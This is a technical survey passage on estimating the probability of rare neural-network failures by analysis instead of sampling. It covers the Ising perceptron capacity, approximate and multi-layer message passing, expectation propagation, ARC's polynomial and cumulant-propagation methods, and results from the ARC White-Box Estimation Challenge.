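The gap between typical and average comes from the angles between weight vectors. If two unit weight vectors have dot product ρ, both neurons are off with probability ¼ + arcsin(ρ)/(2π), compared with ¼ if they were independent. For 30 random vectors in 30 dimensions, ρ is usually about 0.18 in size and can have either sign. To first order, the effects of the 435 pairs on ln p sum to a random total with a standard deviation of about 2.4, which is a factor of 11 in p in either direction. A few layers with unusually well-aligned neurons have much larger volumes, and they pull up the average. Because of this spread, even the typical value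 could easily be ten times too high or too low for a particular layer. Approximate message passing uses the layer's actual weights, so it can capture some of this variation.

As k grows towards 2n, q approaches 1 and the typical volume shrinks to zero. Beyond 2n, almost every random layer has p = 0, because no input except x = 0 turns off all the neurons. The average is still 2^(−k), so the annealed estimate does not reflect this change. Thomas Cover found the limit of 2n in 1965 by counting the regions into which flat boundaries divide space.

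Clark and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Simplified derivations for high-dimensional convex learning problems*, derive this limit in two ways. The first is a shortcut that treats the unknowns as independent of the random data and needs only a few lines of algebra. It gives the right capacity but is inconsistent, because another calculation from the same assumptions gives a different formula. The second, a cavity calculation, includes the missing correlations and removes the contradiction. Clark and Sompolinsky attribute the shortcut's success to a symmetry of the capacity problem, so that success does not justify dropping the Onsager term when estimating a volume.

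### Why binary inputs are different

The replica-symmetric formula works here because the inputs that switch off the layer form an intersection of half-spaces, which is convex. If two inputs switch off the layer, so does every input on the straight line between them, so these inputs cannot split into separate clusters. A Gaussian distribution restricted to a convex region is also log-concave, meaning the logarithm of its density never curves upwards, which rules out two peaks with a valley between them. Barbier, Panchenko and Sáenz (2020) prove in *Strong replica symmetry for high-dimensional disordered log-concave Gibbs measures* that large random systems of this kind keep replica symmetry in a strong sense.

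If each input component can only be +1 or −1, the set of allowed inputs is no longer convex, since the points between two binary inputs are not binary. The problem, which physicists call the Ising perceptron, is then to count the corners of a hypercube that lie inside all k random half-spaces. In approximate message passing, only the variable updates change, because the mean of a ±1 variable is the hyperbolic tangent of the total field acting on it.

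In 1989, Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard predicted that the binary inputs that switch off the layer disappear at about k = 0.833n, even though their average number, 2^(n−k), stays above 1 until k = n. With 1,000 input coordinates and 900 neurons, the average is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, yet almost every layer has no such inputs.

Proving this prediction took more than three decades. Ding and Sun (2018), in *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron*, showed that solutions exist with positive probability below the predicted value, and later work raised this to high probability. Huang (2024), in *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron*, showed that solutions almost never exist above it. Each proof relied on an unproved numerical condition. Shmalo (2026), in *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron*, verified both conditions with interval arithmetic, which accounts for every possible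 rounding error, completing the proof that the capacity is 0.8330786 to seven decimal places.

The solutions are also arranged very differently from those of the convex problem. Gong and Li prove that at any positive ratio of k to n, almost every solution is isolated, meaning that any other solution differs from it in at least a fixed fraction of the n bits. In random k-SAT, clusters appear only once there are enough constraints. Solutions are isolated here because a typical one only just satisfies about √n of the constraints. Flipping one bit breaks each of these with a fixed probability, so the chance that none breaks is about e^(−c√n) for some constant c. If we flip r bits, the chance is about e^(−c√(nr)). When r is a small enough fraction of n, this chance is still tiny after we multiply it by the number of ways to choose the r bits.

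Isolated solutions are an extreme form of replica symmetry breaking, but they cause relatively little trouble when counting solutions. Each cluster contains one solution, so condensation doesn't occur until the solutions run out. According to *Typical and atypical solutions in non-convex neural networks* (2023), physicists can therefore find the capacity of binary models from the point where the replica-symmetric free entropy reaches zero. Michel Talagrand proved the free entropy formula for small k/n.

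### Multiplying in one half-space at a time

ARC has an algorithm for the Gaussian problem that uses no messages. It builds an approximation to the function that equals 1 on inputs that satisfy every constraint and 0 on all others:

1. Start with the constant function 1.
2. Multiply the current function by the indicator of the next half-space, which is 1 inside it and 0 outside.
3. Replace the product with the polynomial of degree at most d that is closest to it in mean squared error over random inputs.
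4. After the last half-space, report the polynomial's average value.

With d = 0, the algorithm keeps only a constant and halves it each time, which gives 2^(−k). With d = 1, it keeps a function of the form c + b·x. Let v be the unit vector that points into the next half-space at right angles to its boundary. For Gaussian inputs, the updates are

c → c/2 + b·v/√(2π), and b → b/2 + c v/√(2π).

For two half-spaces whose vectors have dot product ρ, this gives ¼ + ρ/(2π), while the true value is ¼ + arcsin(ρ)/(2π). At ρ = 0.5, the estimate is 0.330 and the true value is 0.333. The linear part therefore captures most of the effect of the angle between two neurons, and higher degrees add the effects of larger groups.

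ARC compares its algorithm with random sampling that uses N samples, and sets d to the largest whole number such that n^d ≤ N. With 1,000 inputs and a million samples, d is 2. Finding the closest polynomial by ordinary regression would take time proportional to N². ARC avoids this by using Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated when the inputs are Gaussian. Its algorithm then takes about kN time, up to a logarithmic factor, while sampling takes about knN.

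The third step aims to discard the parts of the current function that will matter least to the final answer. Because the remaining half-spaces are random, one can calculate in advance which parts are likely to change the average once those half-spaces are multiplied in. ARC calls keeping only those parts mechanistic sketching. It projects the function onto the leading eigenfunctions of a kernel that describes the remaining factors, and the largest eigenvalue left out limits the error. For half-spaces, this leads to low-degree polynomials.

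ARC has used the same approach to estimate the share of assignments that satisfy a random 3-SAT formula, where it matches or beats sampling up to logarithmic factors. ARC also lists the permanent of a matrix with random +1 or −1 entries among the problems it has solved, though its method still does worse than sampling on other random permanents.

The half-space algorithm needs weight vectors that are equally likely to point in any direction, or a slight generalisation of this condition. ARC has no general solution for weights with arbitrary correlations, and none for learned weights.

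### Is matching sampling enough?

ARC's standard for success, the matching sampling principle, is that the algorithm takes no longer than running the network on N random samples, and that its squared error, averaged over random layers, is no larger than the error from sampling.

A small squared error is easy to achieve when p is tiny. If p is below about 1/N, always answering zero does at least as well as sampling, because its squared error, p², is no larger than sampling's, which is about p/N.

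For 30 inputs and 30 neurons, we can calculate the averages over random layers. With a million samples the results are:

| Estimate of p | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Fraction of a million samples | 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Always 0 | 7.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Always 2⁻³⁰ | 7.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

Always answering zero gives a squared error nearly 13 times smaller than sampling does, and sampling needs about 13 million samples to match it. Answering 2⁻³⁰ instead of zero barely changes the squared error, because most of the error comes from the few layers with unusually large volumes.

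This problem gets worse in larger layers. ARC is mainly interested in sample sizes that grow as a power of n. If k grows in proportion to n, p shrinks exponentially, so an estimate of zero eventually meets the standard for any such sample size. The standard is hard to meet only when k is below roughly log₂ N, or about 20 neurons for a million samples, and in that range sampling can also measure p.

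The permanent of a random n×n ±1 matrix is an even clearer case. The permanent divided by n! is an average of n! uncorrelated products, so its mean square is 1/n!. Estimating this average as zero therefore gives a smaller mean squared error than averaging a random sample of fewer than about n! products.

Passing the test is not evidence that ARC's algorithm is accurate for small p, though none of this shows that it is inaccurate there. ARC treats matching sampling as a minimum. It expects a method that matches sampling on every network, including those with no structure to exploit, to do much better on trained networks, which have a lot of it.

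### Expectation propagation against known probabilities

*Gaussian Probabilities and Expectation Propagation* (Cunningham, Hennig and Lacoste-Julien, 2011) uses a message-passing method to estimate the probability that a Gaussian vector falls inside a region with flat sides, and checks the estimates against accurate values, as an auditor would want. An all-zero layer is a special case, because the k numbers w_a·x form a Gaussian vector with covariances w_a·w_b, and the layer outputs zeros when all of them are negative.

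Expectation propagation replaces each hard constraint with a soft Gaussian factor, so that the whole product is Gaussian and easy to integrate. It improves one factor at a time:

1. Divide the current approximation by the factor for constraint a, which leaves a cavity distribution.
2. Multiply the cavity distribution by the true constraint, and calculate the total probability, mean and variance of the result. This is easy because the constraint cuts in only one direction.
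3. Choose a new Gaussian factor for a that reproduces these three numbers.
4. Repeat for all the constraints until nothing changes, then integrate the product to estimate p.

The first step serves the same purpose as the Onsager correction, since it removes a constraint's own influence before updating that constraint. Unlike approximate message passing, the method keeps the full covariance matrix of x, so it does not need random weights. Keeping the full matrix makes the running time grow as n³ or faster.

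Cunningham and colleagues first tested boxes aligned with the axes, using randomly correlated Gaussians. They drew 1,000 problems for each of eight dimensions from 2 to 100, with probabilities between about 10⁻⁹ and 1. They computed the true values with Alan Genz's numerical integration method, using 500,000 points. The error was typically around 0.01% of ln p and rarely exceeded 1%. At p = 10⁻⁹, errors of those sizes would change p by about 0.2% and 23%. Small probabilities were no harder to estimate than large ones, which is encouraging for rare failures.

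The method usually converged within 10 rounds and ran 10 to 1,000 times faster than numerical integration. It could also produce estimates as small as 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, while the Genz software returned zero below about 10⁻⁶⁵. The accuracy of estimates below that point is unknown because there was nothing to compare them with.

Results were worse for general polyhedra, whose sides face in random directions. With as many pairs of parallel sides as dimensions, typical errors were 10 to 100 times larger than for boxes. In 10 dimensions, increasing the number of pairs from 2 to 64 raised the error by a similar factor. Accuracy depends on how close the constraints are to perpendicular after we rescale space so that the Gaussian is equally wide in every direction. If they are exactly perpendicular, the problem splits into one-dimensional pieces and the answer is exact. In a layer with many more neurons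 than inputs, the constraints are far from perpendicular.

Cunningham and colleagues traced the errors to two effects. The first is redundancy. They took a square region in two dimensions, for which the method is exact, and repeated its constraints up to 1,000 times. The region stayed the same, but the estimate fell further below the true probability with more repetitions. The estimate is also too low for a layer with duplicate neurons. If one neuron is off with probability 0.5, any number of identical copies are all off with probability 0.5, but solving the equations gives 0.44 for two neurons and 0.35 for ten. These estimates are still much closer than the 0.25 and 0.001 given by assuming independence.

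The second effect is extra mass, which makes the estimate too high. If the same square is the overlap of two larger boxes, each box also contains probability outside the square. The method handles the boxes one at a time, and a Gaussian factor cannot cut off this extra probability sharply. The error levels off as the boxes grow, because a Gaussian has little probability far from its centre.

Deleting duplicate constraints and tightening loose ones fixes both of these examples, but doesn't solve the general problem. In a final test, Cunningham and colleagues rotated each copy of the square by 0.18 degrees from the one before. Every constraint helped to define the region, so none could be deleted, but the method still gave estimates that were far too low.

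## Can messages be passed through a whole network?

Messages can be passed through a whole network, at least when its weights are random. Researchers have extended approximate message passing from one layer to many, and the extended method also estimates the log-probability of a given output. But most of the theory behind it concerns outputs that a random network typically produces, while an auditor wants the probability of a rare output from a trained network.

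### The layered factor graph

Consider a network with one hidden layer. Hidden neuron j computes h_j = f(Σ_i W_ji x_i) from the inputs x_i, and the output is a single score s = Σ_j a_j h_j. The network fails if s exceeds a threshold t. The weights are fixed, so the unknowns are the inputs and the hidden activations. The factor graph has:

- an input factor D(x), which weights each input by its probability
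- a layer factor for each hidden neuron, which is 1 if h_j matches the value computed from x and 0 otherwise
- a failure factor, which is 1 if s > t and 0 otherwise.

As in the first section, the partition function Z of this graph equals the failure probability p. The graph of a deeper network has more layer factors but is otherwise the same.

This graph is full of short loops, because any two hidden neurons that share two inputs form one. A fully connected layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons has about 250 billion such loops. *Multi-Layer Generalized Linear Estimation* (Manoel, Krzakala and colleagues, 2017) handles them as single-layer approximate message passing does, by assuming that each connection is weak and random.

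*Tree-AMP* (Baker, Aubin and colleagues, 2020) instead removes the loops by treating all the activations in a layer as one variable. The graph is then a chain from the inputs to the output, and the Bethe formula is exact on a chain. However, an exact message would be a probability distribution over a space with thousands of dimensions. The paper's software package replaces it with a Gaussian that has a separate mean for each neuron but one variance for the whole layer. This is expectation propagation, the method from the previous section, applied to whole layers without the full covariance matrix, which takes a lot of computation.

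### One round of messages

For the network above, each round of Manoel and colleagues' algorithm has five steps:

1. **Inputs to hidden layer.** If x_i currently has mean m_i and variance v_i, the weighted sum entering neuron j is roughly Gaussian. Its variance is V_j = Σ_i W_ji² v_i and its mean is ω_j = Σ_i W_ji m_i − V_j g_j. Here g_j is the backward signal from the previous round, which starts at zero, and the last term is the Onsager correction.
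2. **Hidden layer to output.** Applying f to this Gaussian gives a distribution for h_j. The algorithm multiplies it by exp(B_j h_j − A_j h_j²/2), which is the backward message from the output, and computes the new mean and variance of h_j. The formulas from step 1 then give a mean ω and variance V for the score.
3. **Failure.** The probability that this Gaussian score exceeds t is Φ((ω − t)/√V). Let g be the derivative of its logarithm with respect to ω. The further the score is from failing, the larger g is.
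4. **Output to hidden layer.** The new backward message has B_j = a_j g + A_j × (the mean of h_j) and A_j = −a_j² × dg/dω.
5. **Hidden layer to inputs.** The signal g_j is the derivative, with respect to ω_j, of the logarithm of the average of exp(B_j h_j − A_j h_j²/2). The formulas from step 4 then give a message to each input. Combining it with D gives new values of m_i and v_i.

The rounds continue until the numbers converge, and the Bethe formula then gives an estimate of ln p. Each round needs about as much computation as a forward and a backward pass through the network.

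### An example with 10,000 hidden neurons

Suppose the network has 10,000 standard Gaussian inputs and 10,000 hidden neurons, each of which outputs the sign of its weighted sum. The W_ji are random with variance 1/10,000, each a_j is +0.01 or −0.01, and the network fails if the score exceeds 6.

In the first forward pass, the score and every hidden neuron have mean 0 and variance 1, so the first estimate of the failure probability is Φ(−6), or about 10⁻⁹. This treats the hidden neurons as independent, which is accurate enough if the signs of the a_j are random. But training may have chosen signs that tend to make the neurons' effects on the score reinforce one another. The sum of (Σ_j a_j W_ji)² over all inputs i measures this reinforcement, and is about 1 for random signs. If training has raised it to 2, the score's true variance is 1 + 2/π ≈ 1.64, and the true failure probability is about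 1.4 × 10⁻⁶.

The backward messages bring this correlation into the estimate. The first value of g is 6.16, which pushes every hidden neuron slightly towards the sign that raises the score. The hidden neurons in turn push the inputs. In a later forward pass, the shifted inputs raise the mean score to about 3.9, so failure requires a smaller further push and g falls. Eventually g settles at 3.82 and the mean score at 2.43.

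A Gaussian score with mean 2.43 and variance 1 exceeds 6 with probability 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. The Bethe estimate is then this probability multiplied by 0.0097, the penalty factor for shifting the mean to 2.43.

| Method | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|
| Forward pass with independent neurons | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Multi-layer message passing | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| True value for a very wide network | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ |

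Ignoring the correlations makes the estimate about 1,400 times too low, while message passing makes it 26% too high.

The messages also describe the inputs that cause failures. On average, these inputs are shifted by 4.3 standard deviations along the direction whose components are the sums Σ_j a_j W_ji. On about 53% of failing inputs, each neuron takes the sign that raises the score, compared with 50% normally, so no single neuron looks unusual.

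### What backward messages add

This example does not strictly need backward messages. A forward pass that also tracked the covariances between neurons would find the variance of 1.64 and get the right answer. This would work because the failure comes from small changes in thousands of neurons, so their behaviour on typical inputs predicts their behaviour on failing ones well.

Backward messages matter more when a failure depends on one neuron behaving very unusually. Suppose a single standard Gaussian input x feeds a ReLU neuron h, and the network fails if h > 6. The true failure probability is again Φ(−6), or about 10⁻⁹. Expectation propagation gets there as follows:

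1. On typical inputs, h has mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. If h were Gaussian, the threshold would be 9.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the failure probability would be about 4 × 10⁻²².
2. Under this Gaussian, the failing values of h have a mean of 6.06 and a tiny variance. The backward message is therefore a narrow Gaussian centred near 6.
3. Multiplying the input distribution by this message leaves only values of x near 6. For these inputs the ReLU has no effect, so h = x. Dividing the backward message out again gives a new forward message with mean 0 and variance 1.
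4. The threshold is now 6 standard deviations above the mean, so the estimate is 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is correct.

The first estimate was too low by a factor of more than a trillion, because half of all inputs give h = 0 and those inputs determine most of the mean and variance. After one backward message, the Gaussian describes how h varies among inputs close to failure. Forward-only methods can carry more detailed statistics than a mean and variance, but these still describe typical inputs.

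A single Gaussian cannot describe every set of failing inputs well. If a network can fail in two unrelated ways that are equally likely, the messages may converge to one of them and give half the true probability. Belief propagation undercounts in the same way when it converges to one of several clusters.

According to Baker and colleagues, the algorithm also has no guarantee of converging, although damping the updates often makes it converge in practice. A slower algorithm with two nested loops always converges. But there can be several fixed points, and the messages may not settle at the one with the largest estimate of p, which should be the most accurate.

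### What researchers have proved

Manoel and colleagues derived their algorithm with non-rigorous methods from physics. They assume that the weights in each layer are independent random numbers and that all the layers are very wide. They study signal recovery, which means inferring the network's input from its output. They conjecture that their formulas for the free energy and the smallest possible error are exact in the limit of infinite width.

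Independent weights are a strong assumption. *Inference with Deep Generative Priors in High Dimensions* (Pandit, Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues, 2019) relaxes it with an algorithm called multi-layer vector approximate message passing (ML-VAMP). The theory requires each weight matrix to be rotationally invariant, meaning that rotating its inputs or outputs would not change its probability distribution. Such a matrix can stretch some directions much more than others, which often makes ordinary approximate message passing fail. But the directions must be random, whereas training produces directions that are useful for the task.

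ML-VAMP starts by computing a singular value decomposition of each weight matrix once, which splits the matrix into two rotations and a set of stretching factors. After that, the linear layers require only least-squares calculations, and each neuron's activation function requires a separate one-dimensional calculation.

Pandit and colleagues prove that, as the layers grow at fixed relative widths, a simple recursion called state evolution exactly predicts the algorithm's average error in every round. This is the error in the recovered activations, and it can be small even when the algorithm misses a rare failure. In the example with 10,000 inputs, conditioning on failure shifts the inputs by 4.3 standard deviations in total. Spread over all the inputs, this changes the average squared error by less than 0.2% of an input's variance. The change shrinks to zero as the network gets wider, so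 it cannot be detected using a theorem about the average error.

Another theorem holds for any fixed weights, including trained ones. Every fixed point of the version of ML-VAMP that estimates averages is a stationary point of the Bethe free energy, provided that messages need to agree only in their means and average variances. This shows that the algorithm solves the approximate problem it was designed for, but not that the approximation is accurate.

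*Entropy and mutual information in models of deep neural networks* (2018) addresses the free energy itself, giving a formula for the entropy of each layer's activations in a wide random network. The formula comes from the replica method, and the paper proves it for two layers with independent Gaussian weights. Baker and colleagues extend such formulas to any tree of layers, but describe their derivation as largely conjectural.

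### Tests on random and trained networks

Manoel and colleagues tested their algorithm on three kinds of random two-layer model, each with layers of about 2,000 units. The algorithm's errors matched state evolution's predictions. One model resembles the decoder of an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then reconstructs it. The model's inputs are each +1 or −1, its hidden neurons output signs, and the task is to recover the inputs from a slightly noisy output. Multi-layer message passing did better than ordinary approximate message passing applied one layer at a time, because the one-layer method ignores correlations between the hidden neurons.

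The tests also revealed a hard region, where the output contains enough information to recover the input but the algorithm fails to recover it. In this region the messages converge to the wrong fixed point, so a Bethe estimate computed from them would also be wrong.

Pandit and colleagues used a deeper random network with seven layers. It turns 20 random inputs into 784 values, and a final layer then takes between 10 and 300 noisy measurements of them. Over 1,000 random networks with 100 measurements, the average squared error in the recovered inputs was within about 1 decibel, or 26%, of the theory's prediction. This is encouraging because the theory assumes infinitely many inputs, and this network had only 20. A second version of the algorithm, which looks for the single most likely input, did not match the theory's prediction when there were fewer than 100 measurements.

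They then tried ML-VAMP on a trained network, whose weights do not satisfy the theorem's assumptions. They trained an autoencoder on 50,000 images of handwritten digits and kept the decoder, which turns 20 Gaussian inputs into an image through a hidden layer of 400 ReLU neurons. They erased a horizontal band from the middle of each image and used ML-VAMP to fill it in. The results looked about as good as those from gradient-based optimisation and a sampling method.

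Filling in an image is much easier than estimating a small probability. An algorithm can find a plausible digit even if its estimate of ln p is off by 20, an error that changes p by a factor of 500 million. The same decoder would suit a direct test of probability estimates, with failure defined as, for example, producing an unusually bright image. The decoder is small enough to run a billion times, which would measure a probability of 10⁻⁷ to within 10%.

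### Typical outputs and rare outputs

In a feed-forward network, the free energy that Baker and colleagues compute is −ln p(y), where y is the observed output. If a failure factor replaces the observed output, the free energy becomes −ln p, where p is the failure probability. Their package includes most of the needed components, including Gaussian and binary inputs, linear layers, ReLU-like activations, and a factor for observing only the sign of an output. Together these can represent a fully connected ReLU network that fails when its score is positive. An attention layer would need a new component because it multiplies activations by one another.

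However, no published work appears to have used these free energies to estimate the probability of a rare output. The theory also supports this use less than the formula suggests, because it averages over outputs that the network produces from random inputs. Baker and colleagues note that replica symmetry always holds in this setting, given the correct weights and input distribution. It may break when the assumed model differs from the one that produced the output. The guarantee also doesn't cover an output chosen because it is rare. A result that holds for all but one in a million random outputs could be wrong for every failure if failures are rarer than that.

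In the random layer from the previous section, the choice of output matters a lot even though the weights are completely random. With 30 inputs and 30 neurons, an all-zero output has a typical probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹². There are 2³⁰ possible patterns of on and off neurons, and the layer produces the more probable ones more often, so the geometric mean of the probabilities of the patterns it produces is at least 2⁻³⁰, or 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. An estimate based on typical outputs would therefore be at least 130 times too high for the all-zero output.

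Entropy is even less informative about rare failures, because it is the average of −ln p(y) over the outputs the network produces. A failure with probability 10⁻⁹ contributes only 10⁻⁹ × 20.7, or about 2 × 10⁻⁸, to this average, so an entropy formula would have to be accurate to about that amount to detect it.

The theory's large-width limit is also a problem because it gives ln p divided by the number of inputs. If failure depends on one score, ln p can stay the same as the network grows, and the limit is then zero whether p is 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁹. In the example with 10,000 inputs, the estimate that was 1,400 times too low had an error in ln p of only 0.0007 per input, which the infinite-width theorems would not rule out.

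### When the weights are unknown

Researchers have also used message passing to train networks. As in Gardner's perceptron problem, each training example constrains the unknown weights, and Z measures how many weight settings fit the data.

Training a perceptron with binary weights is NP-complete in the worst case. Mézard and Mora (2008) report in *Constraint satisfaction problems and neural networks* that algorithms based on belief propagation still do well on large random problems, even fairly close to the capacity of about 0.83 patterns per weight given in the previous section.

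In *The committee machine*, Aubin, Maillard and colleagues (2018) study a network with one hidden layer. Each of its K hidden neurons outputs +1 or −1, and the network outputs the majority value. A "teacher" network with random weights labels random Gaussian inputs, and a "student" with the same architecture tries to learn the teacher's weights. The researchers prove the replica formula for the free entropy, subject to one unproved technical assumption.

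Aubin and colleagues' version of approximate message passing learns as well as any method could over a wide range of conditions, but when K is large there is a hard region where it does not. If there are α training examples per input dimension, with α proportional to K, the lowest achievable error falls as 1.25K/α, but the error from message passing in the hard region does not fall to zero as α increases. They consider this strong evidence that no efficient algorithm would succeed there.

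The committee machine also shows that message passing can find a good solution but undercount the solutions. Swapping two hidden neurons does not change the output, so every set of K different neurons can appear in K! orders. With few examples, the best estimate gives all the hidden neurons the same weights. With enough examples, each student neuron matches a particular teacher neuron, and the messages settle on one order. For K = 10, a count based on that fixed point would include only one of about 3.6 million equivalent orders. The student would still predict well, and the free entropy per weight would hardly change in a large network.

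These results show that message passing can converge and find good weights in some networks with hidden layers. But they come from random patterns and teacher networks, so they do not establish that the messages would converge on a network trained on real data. They also provide little evidence about failure probabilities, because the share of weight settings that fit a data set is a different quantity from the share of inputs on which one particular network fails. Beyond a single layer, the two problems also have different structures. In training, many known examples share one unknown set of weights and each example has its own hidden activations, whereas an audit has known weights and one unknown input with one set of activations.

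## Does analysis beat sampling on deep random networks?

On wide random networks with a few layers, an analytical method called cumulant propagation estimates average outputs with far less computation than sampling, and its advantage is especially large for rare outputs. On deeper networks of the same width, sampling does better. Cumulant propagation carries means, covariances and higher-order correlations of the activations forward through the network. Of the methods researchers have tested on rare network outputs, it is the most similar to the cavity method.

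### Independence as a starting guess

Like the cavity method, cumulant propagation starts by guessing that quantities are independent. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu give the rule that if we know the averages of X and Y but nothing about how they are related, we should guess that the average of XY is the product of the two averages.

The main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so we would expect about N/(ln N)² pairs below N. Known correlations raise this estimate by about 30%. For example, if x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. For primes that differ by 1, the same guess fails because either x or x + 1 is even.

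The paper cites several existing uses of such reasoning, including Mézard and Zecchina's 2002 work applying the cavity method to random satisfiability. Belief propagation accounts for correlations through its messages, whereas cumulant propagation calculates them directly.

The paper's own version of cumulant propagation, for circuits that add and multiply numbers, could give impossible answers because it saved time by tracking only some correlations and setting the rest to zero. Suppose five variables y₁, …, y₅ each have variance 1, neighbours have covariance 0.9, and we set the other covariances to zero. The estimated variance of y₁ − y₂ + y₃ − y₄ + y₅ is then 5 − 8 × 0.9 = −2.2, although a variance cannot be negative. Filling in the missing covariances with the least structured values that fit the known ones gives a variance of about 1.

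### Carrying cumulants through a network

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a more accurate version for neural networks. The networks are fully connected, with n neurons in every layer, standard Gaussian inputs, and independent Gaussian weights with variance 2/n. The algorithm takes the weights of one network and estimates its average output over all inputs.

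Cumulants are statistics that describe a distribution in more detail as their order increases. First-order cumulants are means, second-order cumulants are covariances, and third-order cumulants measure skewness, including joint skewness between neurons. For a Gaussian distribution, all cumulants above the second order are zero.

The algorithm tracks cumulants up to some order K. It starts with the known cumulants of the inputs and repeats two steps for each layer:

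1. **Weights.** If the activations have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, then multiplying them by the weight matrix W gives mean Wμ and covariance WΣWᵀ. Higher cumulants follow a similar rule, and this step adds no error.
2. **Activation function.** The algorithm writes the activation function f as a Hermite expansion, a series of polynomials suited to a Gaussian with the neuron's mean and variance. It combines the coefficients with the cumulants of the neurons' inputs to get the cumulants of their outputs, and drops the smaller terms.

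Dropping terms works because each neuron adds up many weakly related inputs, so the sum is close to Gaussian. The higher cumulants tend to shrink as the network gets wider. Approximate message passing also relies on these sums being close to Gaussian.

### One covariance step for ReLU

With K = 2, the method is called covariance propagation. Consider two ReLU neurons whose inputs are Gaussian with mean 0, variance 1 and covariance ρ. The covariance of their outputs is

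c₁²ρ + c₂²ρ²/2 + c₃²ρ³/6 + …,

where the c's are the Hermite coefficients of ReLU. Here c₁ is ½, the probability that the neuron is on, c₂ is 1/√(2π), and c₃ is zero. The covariance is therefore ρ/4 + ρ²/(4π) plus much smaller terms.

At width 256, ρ is typically about 1/√256, or 0.06. The first term is then 0.0150 and the second is 0.0003, so keeping only the first gives an answer 2% too low. These errors mostly cancel when the next layer combines them with random weights.

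The same shortcut fails for a neuron's variance, which is its covariance with itself. Here ρ = 1, and at any width the first term gives 0.25, which is 27% below the true variance of ½ − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.341. The errors also do not cancel, because the next layer multiplies variances by squared weights, which are never negative. If a neuron in the next layer has mean input 0, its estimated average output will be about 14% too low.

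Wu and colleagues avoid this by calculating the variance exactly, as the average of f² minus the square of the average of f. Both averages are one-dimensional integrals. Higher cumulants have the same problem whenever a neuron appears more than once, as in a third-order cumulant with neuron i twice and neuron j once. The algorithm handles these cases by expanding powers of f as well as f itself.

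When K is odd, the algorithm also needs one number that summarises the next order. For K = 1, this number is the total variance, because the average output of a ReLU depends on the variance of its input. When Wu and colleagues removed both adjustments, the error stopped shrinking as the network got wider. According to *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Alignment Research Center, 2026), researchers found these details only after they made beating random sampling their explicit goal.

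### What Wu and colleagues proved

The method's mean squared error falls as 1/nᴷ as the width n grows. To reach a mean squared error of about 1/n², random sampling needs about n² samples, each taking about n² operations per layer, for a total of about n⁴. Covariance propagation reaches the same error in about n³ operations, because its slowest step is multiplying n × n matrices.

More generally, Wu and colleagues prove that the method can reach a mean squared error of order ε² in time n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The theorem has several conditions:

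- The depth stays fixed as the width grows.
- The activation functions are polynomials. This excludes ReLU, though Wu and colleagues expect the result to extend to it.
- The target ε² is no larger than order 1/n², and shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.
- The error is an average over random weights, so the estimate for an individual network could be worse.

For less demanding targets, they prove only that the method matches sampling, which is the standard ARC sets for such estimates. The extra factor of n comes from storing cumulants of order 3 and above in compressed form.

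ARC also conjectured that analysis can always beat sampling by at least a logarithmic factor. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports a counterexample that an internal OpenAI model found. But Hilton and colleagues achieved the conjectured speed-up for several problems, including estimating the share of assignments that satisfy a random formula.

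### Width helps and depth hurts

Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks with widths of 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers. They measured the true averages using 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) random samples per network, and compared methods by the number of arithmetic operations.

At width 256, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with 2 hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with 4. With 8 hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads its samples more evenly, improved on ordinary sampling by at most a factor of about 10. Results for GELU and tanh activation functions were similar to those for ReLU.

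These comparisons somewhat favour cumulant propagation because the operation counts assume efficient code that does not exist yet. When measured by actual running time, the method still beat sampling on networks with 2 hidden layers but often lost on deeper ones.

Each layer adds error to the analytic estimate, whereas sampling error does not grow with depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the analytic estimate's mean squared error grows as (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, and their experiments roughly agree. Doubling the depth would therefore multiply the error by 4 for K = 2 and by 16 for K = 4.

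A public contest has since tested much deeper networks. Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) acknowledges that ARC's methods break down as depth grows, and invites others to improve on them. Contestants may use any method to estimate the average outputs of random ReLU networks. The first prize round used 32-layer networks of width 256. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods in that round tended to be variations of sampling. For the second round, the organisers made the networks four times as wide and half as deep to give cumulant methods a better chance.

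*A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant's forum post from August 2026, summarises the published entries. One team found that the K = 3 method's advantage over sampling fell from 46 times at 4 layers to 1.3 times at 32. According to the post, a layer with these random weights passes on an error in the means at roughly its original size, so errors from all the layers accumulate. With K = 4, the program ran out of memory on a 32-layer network even with 122 gigabytes.

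Analysis still improved a sampler. The same team calculated the average activations at layer 6 analytically, then used the difference between these and the sampled averages to correct the final estimate. This made sampling 2.39 times more efficient. The contestants with the lowest errors had not published their methods, so the census does not show how well analysis can do at this depth.

### The rare-event test

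To test estimates of small probabilities, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU layer with a threshold function, which outputs 1 if its input z is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is the probability that z exceeds 3. Each network had width 256 and three ReLU layers before the threshold. They used 205 random seeds and sorted the results by true probability into seven groups, each spanning a factor of ten.

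They ran cumulant propagation with K = 3, which took about as much computation as N = 5,695 random samples. They compared it with four other methods:

- **Plain sampling** counts how often z exceeds 3.
- **Gaussian extrapolation** estimates the mean and variance of z from samples, then assumes that z is Gaussian.
- **Cumulant extrapolation** also estimates the third cumulant from samples, then applies the last step of cumulant propagation.
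- **Zero** always gives an estimate of zero.

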